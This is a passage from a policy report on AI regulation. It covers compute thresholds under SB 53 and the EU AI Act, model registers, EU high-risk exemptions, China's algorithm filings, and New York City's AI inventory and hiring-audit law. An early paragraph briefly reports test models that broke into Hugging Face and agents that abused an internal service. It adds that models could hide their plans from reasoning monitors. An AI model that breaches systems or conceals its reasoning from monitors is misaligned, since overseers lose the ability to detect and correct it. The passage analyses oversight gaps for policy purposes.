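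Employees could fill part of that gap. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who warn the authorities about a danger or a violation, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jason Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who notices something odd while running the internal software service that the agents abused might fall outside the definition and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Legislature could fix both this and the lack of investigative powers with a short amendment.

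A developer can report only what it discovers, and it will discover less the better its models are at deceiving it. No amendment to the law would remove this problem. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on the July tests. It later found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. A law can require companies to run such monitors, but the monitors could still miss a model that has learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning.

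## Counting training compute to decide who is covered

A reporting duty is of little use unless companies can tell whether it applies to them. Under California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, that depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations were used to train a model.

Lawmakers care about danger, but no test measures it reliably, and a company may need to know whether a law applies before its model exists. Training compute avoids both problems. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers describe with formulas called scaling laws. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) also gave administrative reasons for using compute. Developers can calculate it and know roughly how much they will use before training, and outsiders can check it, at least in principle. Heim and Koessler recommended using it as a first filter to choose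 which models to examine more closely.

### The thresholds and their legal effects

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (2025) | 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video | The Commission will normally treat the model as general-purpose, so its provider must document it and have a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
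| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to tell the federal government about its training and safety tests |
| SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | The developer must report critical safety incidents; with revenue above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and can face penalties |

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The EU threshold is still 10²⁵ after a round of amendments, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026. California's first review of its definitions is due by January 2027, according to the law firm BCLP.

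The EU threshold creates only a presumption that a model is covered. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Unlike SB 53, the EU rules therefore let officials correct the proxy when it is plainly wrong, though this makes coverage a little less certain.

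The Commission can also change the compute threshold itself without a new law. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

### Working out the number

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. Processing a token uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

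The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's. The model would have crossed the EU threshold about a quarter of the way through training, after 4.1 trillion tokens. But Meta could have calculated this while planning the run, so under today's rules the two-week period could start before training.

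The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" but favor it because it is a single number that providers can estimate without much trouble. This is true for a model like Llama, where a company and an official could each easily calculate the number and get the same answer.

### What counts as training

The answer is less clear when a company builds on an existing model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small dataset for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning Llama on ten billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²² operations, less than 0.1 percent of the original total. The law has to specify whether the operations used to train the original model also count toward the fine-tuning company's total.

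According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model in the EU generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. It then has to document only its own changes. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, points out that this threshold is hard to apply when the original compute is unknown. The firm had also seen institutions change a model's abilities substantially with far less compute than the threshold. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a model that was fine-tuned on examples of insecure computer code and also began advising people unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman.

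California's rule is less clear. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, reads SB 53 as adding the original model's compute to the fine-tuner's. Airbnb heavily uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On Curl's reading, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service, but nobody outside Alibaba could say for sure because the company has not disclosed Qwen's training compute. However, the Act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use, which probably excludes Airbnb. That definition would also exclude a company that fine-tuned a very capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) into something dangerous, a gap that Curl also recognises.

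Distillation, or training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", also complicates the count. Training a student with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. But if a teacher with a trillion parameters generated five trillion of those tokens, it used another 10²⁵ operations, at about two operations per parameter for each token. The total is then 1.6 × 10²⁵.

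The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning data produced by a model, according to the news site PPC Land. The student would therefore cross the EU threshold, but its developer would need to know the teacher's size to work this out. A developer that bought the text through another company's service might not know it. According to the law firm Davis Polk's summary, SB 53 counts the original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) and other "material modifications", and does not mention synthetic data. Curl suggests that California may need to add the teacher's training compute to the student's. That would close the gap, but it would also classify every student with a big enough teacher as a frontier model, including weak students.

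A company can also train several models separately and merge them. The EU Act counts the "cumulative" computation, which suggests adding the runs together. SB 53 starts counting from the original training run, and it is unclear which run that would be for a merged model.

These are all drafting faults, and an agency could fix most of them by publishing worked examples. The Commission has begun to do this in its guidelines, where it explains that a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. In *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere, an AI developer that might have to do the counting, asks for clearer methods of measuring FLOP.

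The legal thresholds count the compute used for reinforcement learning but not the compute a model uses when it answers. Many recent models work through a problem at length before replying, and they often do better the longer they work. The research group Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster at about the time developers scaled up both this kind of computing and reinforcement learning. Better drafting would not fix the omission, because the amount of compute depends on what people ask the model after its release, so a developer could not add it up in advance. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that thresholds are acceptable as a temporary way to get the biggest developers talking to the government, but unsuitable for rules that impose real costs.

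### A fixed threshold and a moving technology

As methods improve, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, according to three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will be matched by one that takes 10²⁵ in about 20 to 27 months. A fixed threshold will then miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to catch. Meanwhile, spending on computing keeps growing, so California's law may also cover more developers than intended, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns.

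Much of the improvement in training efficiency comes from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, and none of it would appear in a count of operations. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the largest models may not have gained as much.

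There are signs that progress has recently sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the "pretraining loss" of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

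The analysis plots loss against release dates rather than operations, so this does not mean that a given amount of compute now produces seven times as much progress. A commenter called gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the delayed research and a large backlog of computing power all at once. Two broader capability indexes show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Because progress may be uneven, a regulator's annual review that assumes a steady rate could be badly out of date by the time it reaches the legislature.

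In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which OpenAI released these figures, Pachocki (2026) proposed using loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Unlike compute, loss would reflect better data and methods, but it would leave out everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did.

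Loss would also be harder to administer than compute. OpenAI measured it on private code that officials don't have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. An agency could partly solve these problems by keeping a secret test text, but it would then have to run the test on every company's unfinished model, which is much more work than checking the multiplication behind a compute figure.

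### Have developers stopped just below a threshold?

I know of no public evidence that any developer has deliberately kept a model just below a compute threshold. Curl describes ways to do it but no case of anyone doing so. If developers responded to thresholds as homeowners in Ludlow responded to the window tax, by stopping at nine windows, models might cluster just below 10²⁶ operations.

This is only mildly reassuring, because such a cluster would be very hard to see. Oates and Schwab had exact window counts for hundreds of homes, whereas few models come near 10²⁶ and many developers keep their figures secret. Developers also have an innocent reason to use less compute, since they have to pay for it, as Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* observes. The temptation to stay under the threshold is probably weak for now, though, because filing a few reports under SB 53 costs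 very little compared with a training run of this size, and a company would be foolish to weaken its best model to avoid them. A law with expensive duties would better test whether developers limit compute to escape regulation.

### Who could check a declared figure

A provider that notifies the Commission must give its estimate of the training compute and explain how it calculated it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to fine a provider €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). An examiner with access to a model can count its parameters but has to get the number of tokens from the company's training records. In California, a developer decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and SB 53 does not require it to state a figure.

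A cloud company's bill could help, but it gives only a rough estimate of the number of operations. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At the chip's full rated speed, that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Meta reported getting about 40 percent of full speed, which brings the total down to 4.4 × 10²⁵, close to the figure from the formula. Someone with only the bill could not tell whether the model was above California's threshold.

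A computing bill also doesn't show whether the customer used the time to train one model, train ten or answer users' questions. Some developers, including Meta and Google, own large data centres and can train without an outside provider. Others rent from companies that have invested in them, so the company keeping the records has a financial interest in the developer.

Customer-identification rules would help establish who is behind an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report when one of them trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal did not extend to American customers. It would also have been hard to apply to a customer who split a training run among several providers, because each provider would see only its own part and someone would have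 to add the parts together.

Outsiders can estimate compute from what a company publishes about its model, data and chips. Epoch AI does this for hundreds of models. It considers its most confident estimates accurate to within about a factor of three, and its most speculative ones to within a factor of about thirty. If Meta had published less, and outsiders had confidently estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵, the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The model would certainly have exceeded the EU threshold, but it might or might not have exceeded California's. Such an estimate would justify an inquiry but would not prove a breach.

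Even so, the weakness in enforcement is a drafting fault. Training logs and chip records exist, and a court could understand them if an agency had the power to obtain them. A run of 10²⁶ operations would also be hard to hide from a company's own accountants. On H100 chips running at 40 percent of full speed, it would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

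### Proposals for a register of models

A threshold determines which developers the law covers, but it doesn't give the government a list of them. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed a minimal national register to supply one. Hadfield, who is one of the paper's four authors, made the case again in 2026. The two proposals ask for similar information:

| | McKernon and colleagues | Hadfield |
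|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer, parameters, training compute, architecture, hardware, functions, whether it is open-source | Parameters and training compute |
| Training data | Amount, type and origin | Amount, nature and sources |
| Safety | Test methods and results, security, monitoring after release | Tests done, and what the developer knows of capabilities and risks |
| Enforcement | Fines based on turnover; users must check that a model is registered | Penalties for false or incomplete entries, and for commercial buyers who fail to check |

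McKernon and colleagues suggest registering any model that exceeds 10²⁶ operations, 10¹⁴ training tokens or 10¹² active parameters (the ones in use at a given moment). The compute threshold would drop to 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A developer could not avoid registration just by keeping compute low, since exceeding any one threshold is enough. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. A new version of a registered model would need a full entry only if it were substantially bigger, say by 20 percent, or came out some years later.

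The original proposal, by Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, set the threshold just beyond the largest model then available, because the government's knowledge ended there. Hadfield does not claim that danger begins at that point, so the faults of compute as a proxy matter much less. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer only has to fill in a form with facts it should already have. The register also does well on economy for this reason, provided that the agency employs people who can understand the forms.

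The duty on buyers is a clever part of the plan because customers can look up a model without knowing anything about AI, and a developer that fails to register loses sales. Hadfield compares it to employers' duty to check that a new worker has the right to work. But customers can confirm only that an entry exists, not that its figures are true. They also can't tell whether an unlisted model is illegal or too small to need listing. The agency could fix this second problem by issuing exemption numbers to smaller models, but that would create more paperwork for companies the law is meant to leave alone.

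Models used only internally have no customers to check them. McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before public release. They accept that a model can do harm before then, but think following models through development would take much more government capacity and cooperation from companies. The Hugging Face breach makes that compromise look worse than it did in 2024. A short registry entry at the start of a large training run, with test results added later, would close most of this gap in coverage for little extra work.

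Hadfield also wants the government to be able to suspend a registration, which would stop buyers from using the model. This would make registration close to licensing. An agency can register models without knowing how dangerous each one is, but it would need to know that before it could responsibly suspend a registration.

### Covering companies instead of models

A law could also cover companies based on their size or spending, regardless of which models they train. SB 53 does this in part through its revenue test. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the law should regulate frontier developers as companies, and suggested annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. Curl proposes counting a model's cumulative compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. That would include Google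 and exclude Airbnb, though "substantial" is vague enough that it could cause long legal disputes.

Revenue is the easiest of these measures to check, because accountants and tax officials already examine it, but it is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product has almost no revenue. Spending on AI research is closer to what lawmakers care about but harder to define. A carmaker might say that its self-driving team does ordinary engineering. Tax offices already handle disputes over what counts as research, because many countries give tax relief for it and companies try to claim as much of their work as they can. When filing with an AI regulator, a company would instead want to report as little research as possible, so an agency that could see both filings could check one against the other.

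Covering companies avoids most of the arguments about distillation, synthetic data and merged models, and it reaches models that a company never releases. It misses small firms that download and modify a powerful model, but compute thresholds mostly miss them too. In November 2026 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed which companies to cover among the decisions California had to make to implement its law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised lawmakers to plan for replacing a metric as well as updating its value.

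The most workable arrangement is probably to use spending to decide which companies must file, and to have those companies record the compute of each large model in a confidential register. A company could not then avoid filing by training one model a little differently, and officials would have the true figures they need to judge whether a compute threshold still makes sense.

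## The European register of high-risk AI systems

A small company can train a model far below any compute threshold and sell it to employers who use it to reject job applicants. The EU AI Act covers such products through a second set of rules, which depend on what a system is for. The system's supplier, called its provider, must describe it in a public EU database before putting it on the market. A provider can decide that its own system is not high-risk and avoid most of the rules, but it must still register the system.

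### What goes into the database

Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that an outside body already has to inspect, such as a lift, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act. That list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration and border control, the courts, and elections.

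Only systems on the Annex III list have to be registered. Those that help run roads or supply power and water go into national registers instead, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for a trial version of the database.

Under Article 71 of the EU AI Act, the Commission runs the database, but providers and public bodies that use high-risk systems enter the information. Private employers and banks do not have to register the systems they use. A provider must prove its identity when it signs up, and then describes its own product. The public can read most entries, but those on policing, migration and border control go into a closed section.

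The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what each entry must contain. A provider that has exempted its system has much less to fill in:

| Information | High-risk system | Exempted system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name and contact details | Yes | Yes |
| Product name, purpose and whether it is still on the market | Yes | Yes |
| Outline of the data it uses and how it works | Yes | No |
| Countries where it is available | Yes | No, since July 2026 |
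| Declaration of conformity and instructions for use | Yes | No |
| Which exemption the provider claims | Not applicable | Yes |
| Summary of the reasons for the exemption | Not applicable | No, since July 2026 |

Even the fuller entry consists mostly of the provider's own claims. In the declaration of conformity, the provider states that it has followed the law, and only biometric systems may need a certificate from an outside inspector.

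### How a provider exempts its own system

The provider of a system goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether the intended use is on the Annex III list. If not, it has nothing to register.
2. It checks whether the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate or predict something about them. A listed system that does this is always high-risk.
3. It looks for an exemption among the four in the table below.
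4. It writes down its assessment before putting the system on the market.
5. It registers the system and names the exemption.
6. It gives the written assessment to a national authority if the authority asks.

| Exemption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Polishing the language of a report |
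| It looks for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result | Flagging a teacher whose marks have become unusually harsh |
| It prepares for an assessment | Translating papers before an official reads them |

Nobody outside the company has to approve the decision. The wording also leaves unclear whether meeting one of these conditions is enough, or whether the provider must separately show that the system poses no significant risk. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with examples by 2 February 2026, but released a draft on 19 May (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026). According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft's examples of a narrow procedural task include turning unstructured data into structured data.

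Suppose a company sells employers a program that copies the qualifications from each CV into a spreadsheet. This looks like a narrow procedural task. If the program also scores the applicants, it is profiling them and is high-risk. But the company could register either version as "organises job applications" and claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. An official reading the entry would learn who makes the program, what the company says it is for and whom to call. To find out whether it scores applicants, the official would need the written assessment and probably the program itself, because the company writes the assessment too.

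The closed section can contain even less information, because the entry for an exempted police or border system omits the exemption claimed, according to ai-act-law.eu's copy of the Act.

An exemption also removes a cross-check. A public body that registers its use of a high-risk system must link to the provider's entry, so it will notice if there isn't one. A public body using an exempted system doesn't have to register.

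### A dispute over €100 per company

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to stop requiring registration of exempted systems. Businesses had complained about the paperwork, and the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) called the requirement an unjustified burden because "these AI systems do not pose significant risk". Providers would still have had to write an assessment and show it to an authority on request.

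The Commission estimated the saving as follows:

222,750 companies using AI × ⅓ that develop it × 10% with high-risk products × 20% exempt = 1,485 companies

1,485 companies × 2.5 hours × €40 an hour = €148,500 a year

This saving is €100 per company, and at most 0.05 percent of the €297–433 million a year that the Commission expected to save through its changes to the AI Act. The estimate is rough because it assumes one registration per company and treats the saving as annual, even though part of the 2.5 hours is for signing up, which a provider does once. The 20 percent is also an assumption, but if all 7,425 companies with high-risk products claimed an exemption, registration would still cost only €742,500.

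The Commission's argument was also circular, because it called the exempted systems low-risk when the only evidence for this would usually be the provider's own judgment. Without an entry in the register, an authority might never learn that there was a judgment to check. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU's data protection bodies advised against the change because it would undermine accountability and public trust. IAPP reported that industry largely welcomed it, while civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole in enforcement.

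The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the duty to register because registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). To cut costs, they removed two items from the entry.

One of the two items was "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption, in the old wording preserved in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*. It was the most useful item for an official deciding which companies to question. The provider must write a full assessment anyway, so summarising it should take little extra work. Even if each summary took an hour, removing the requirement would save about €59,400 a year across the EU, on the Commission's figures. The other item was the list of countries where the system was available. Without it, an official in Portugal can't use the register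 to tell which exempted systems are sold there.

So the legislators were right to keep the register, but they made a poor bargain over its contents.

### Why the high-risk rules are late

The same regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first old deadline.

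Official documents give two main reasons. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and the two bodies missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the Commission reported that many had not done so. The regulation itself cites both delays, along with the lack of alternative guidance, some of which was the Commission's responsibility.

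These documents show that the preparations were late, but they do not prove that the rules had to wait 16 months. The standards are voluntary, so their absence made compliance harder and more expensive, but not impossible. The European Commission estimated the extra cost at €68–204 million a year, based on 44 responses to a survey of companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early.

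The Commission calculated from respondents' answers that costs would rise by 34 percent on average without standards. That average seems to include the 40 percent of respondents who gave no estimate, as if they expected no increase. Excluding them raises it to about 57 percent. The true effect might be larger or smaller than either figure. The Commission admitted that it had no reliable figures for compliance costs because most of the Act did not yet apply.

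There is less evidence on national authorities. The Commission said only that the delays suggested the system might not be working in time, and it expected most costs to businesses to be indirect. But some governments reported that they lacked money and staff and were competing with private companies for the same experts. These shortages were probably the more serious problem for enforcement, because an authority without staff can't check an exemption.

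Politics also mattered, because European leaders had been calling for simpler rules to help businesses compete. The Commission at first proposed to start the high-risk duties once standards or other guidance were ready, or on a final date if they were not ready by then. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records that Denmark and Ireland were among the governments that preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but the duties will now begin on those dates even if the standards are late again.

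The delay has left it unclear when companies must start registering their systems. Maximilian Henning reported in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (2026) that the Commission did not expect to open the database until the second half of 2027. But the legislators had not postponed the article that contains the duty to register, so companies may have had to use the database from 2 August 2026. A company could argue that the rules defining a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, so it has nothing to register before then. That seems the more sensible reading, but the legislators could have settled the question with one sentence.

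Systems already on the market before the new dates will mostly be exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. Selling one unit in time also exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Tech Policy Press that the exemption gives companies a reason to bring risky systems to market early. Because of the exemption, the register will also be incomplete when it opens, even if every company obeys the law.

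### China's filings

China has had a working register since 2022. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires companies to file recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of starting the service, a company must submit its name, the kind of service, the type of algorithm and an assessment of the algorithm's risks. The regulator has 30 working days to accept a complete filing or explain why it has refused an incomplete one. The public sees a short description, but the assessment stays confidential.

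The first public list, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms. By the spring of 2025, there were more than 3,000 entries just for "deep synthesis" algorithms, which generate or alter text, images, sound or video.

Generative AI services offered to the public face a stricter procedure. Provincial officials examine each application before the national regulator reviews it. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. Under a technical standard from 2024, the company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political content that the government forbids. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The system must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a separate list of those it should not answer. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials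 have also run their own tests.

This is closer to a licence than a register, because a company generally cannot launch the service until officials accept it. It also takes far more work than collecting names and addresses. Officials can run the test because they can see what they are judging, which is a chatbot's answers to set questions. A good result is evidence that the chatbot follows the censorship rules on similar questions, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model could help someone break into a computer network.

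China also has third parties help enforce its filing rules. App stores must check that deep synthesis apps have completed their filings, much as buyers would under Hadfield's proposed register of large models. In August 2023 Apple removed more than a hundred AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the generative AI rules took effect. Losing access to customers probably worries a company more than the maximum fine of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for failing to file an algorithm. The generative AI rules do not cover systems that a company uses only internally.

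### New York City's inventory

New York City has an easier task because it only has to list the algorithmic tools used by its own agencies, which report them each year under Local Law 35 of 2022. The city doesn't need to find unknown companies or persuade a court to let it inspect them, since the agencies work for the mayor.

Even so, the list is incomplete. State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli audited the city's oversight of AI in 2023 and again in 2026. The second audit found that the city had only partly carried out the earlier recommendations by April, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city had made progress on defining AI and had begun to assess risks, but it still had no complete inventory and no formal process for public complaints. The auditors criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools and for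 making some risk assessments voluntary.

A city spokesperson replied that the inventory published in March listed a record number of tools. Agencies may be reporting more fully or just using more AI, but either way the count does not show how many tools are missing.

The city could find some of the missing tools by comparing the inventory with its contracts and invoices. This would miss programs staff wrote themselves and AI features a supplier added to software the city already owned. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to examine the tools and take complaints. The office was due by June 2026, and the city had budgeted for six posts, but Route Fifty found no further announcements about its work.

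### What a cheap register is worth

The EU register collects useful information cheaply. For about €100 per company, officials can find out who supplies a system and whom to call when something goes wrong. If an employer's software turns out to discriminate, an authority can look up the provider in minutes and ask for its file. Journalists and rejected applicants can also look up the provider, but only the authority can demand the file. The register is valuable even if some entries are misleading.

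But a register can't show that its entries are true. New York's experience suggests that it will also miss systems, even when the government controls everyone who has to report. If a provider wrongly decides that its product falls outside Annex III, there will be no entry to check.

Random audits like Denmark's would help with false entries, because there may be well over a thousand exempted systems to sample. If officials examined 150 of them at random and spent two days on each, the audit would take 300 working days and cost about €72,000 at the salary the Commission assumes for a national official. If 30 of the exemptions were wrong, the true share of wrong exemptions would probably be between 14 and 26 percent. Officials would then know whether wrongful self-exemption was a minor problem or a common way to avoid the law.

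The samplers could also prove individual breaches. An examiner who runs a program and reads its documentation can usually establish whether it scores job applicants. The Act lets authorities fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. Missing entries are harder to find. The best leads would come from outside the provider, in purchase records, complaints and public bodies' own register entries. The EU could also make large private employers and banks register the high-risk systems they use, though that would cost more.

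Certainty is the weakest of the three. A provider and an official could easily disagree about whether a task is "narrow" or "preparatory", and for now even about whether the duty to register has begun. Most of this uncertainty comes from faulty drafting. The Commission can publish final guidelines with many borderline cases, and the legislators could clarify the starting date. They could also restore the summary of reasons, so officials could quickly see how each provider had understood the exemption.

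## New York City's audits of hiring software

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an independent auditor must test certain kinds of hiring software for bias, and the employer must publish the results, before the employer can use the software to screen job applicants. The EU register, by contrast, relies on companies' own descriptions of their software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, and few other laws that require AI audits have been in force long enough to show how they work.

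### Duties and fines

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

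An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is a failure to give notice, but the law does not make clear whether to count failures of notice by applicant. An employer that fails to notify 1,000 applicants on the first day it uses a tool would owe at most $500 if that is one violation, but could owe up to $500,000 if each applicant counts separately.

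### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to explain what this meant. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies if the employer does any of three things with the software's score, ranking or recommendation:

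- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

An earlier draft also covered employers that let a score "modify" such a conclusion, but the department dropped that word.

To be covered by the law, the software must also determine, at least in part, what information to use and how much weight to give it. The law does not cover a formula that awards five points for a degree because a manager picked that number.

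The test about weight is easy to get around. Imagine an employer that always gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight:

| How the employer weighs applicants | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| Score 40%, interview 30%, references 30% | Yes |
| Score 40%, interview 40%, references 20% | No |
| Score 40%, "interview and references" 60% | Apparently not |

In the last row, the employer has only combined two criteria under one name, and the rules don't define what counts as a single criterion. A homeowner in Ludlow had to give up some daylight to avoid the window tax, but this employer only has to change one line of its hiring policy. The law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers they can properly say the law does not cover them if human managers play the predominant role in the decision.

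### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selected, then divides it by the highest share for any group. If the software selects 30 percent of one group and 40 percent of the most-selected group, the first group's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor does this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

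US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.75 can keep using the software if it publishes the figure. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure might help a rejected applicant sue.

When a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This can miss bias near the top of the list. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

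Small groups also make the ratios unstable. In one of the city's own worked examples, 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives a ratio of 0.33. One more woman above the median would have raised it to 0.44. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, which avoids some meaningless figures but often removes Native American applicants from the results.

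### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched in the autumn of 2023 for the documents the law requires. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, checking its website and its pages on two job sites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

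It would be easy to conclude that about 95 percent of employers were breaking the law, but Wright and colleagues refuse to do so. They list seven possible reasons for an employer's silence, and only some of them are violations:

| Why the students found nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such software | No |
| It uses some but has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if it is wrong |
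| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Probably, because the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place |

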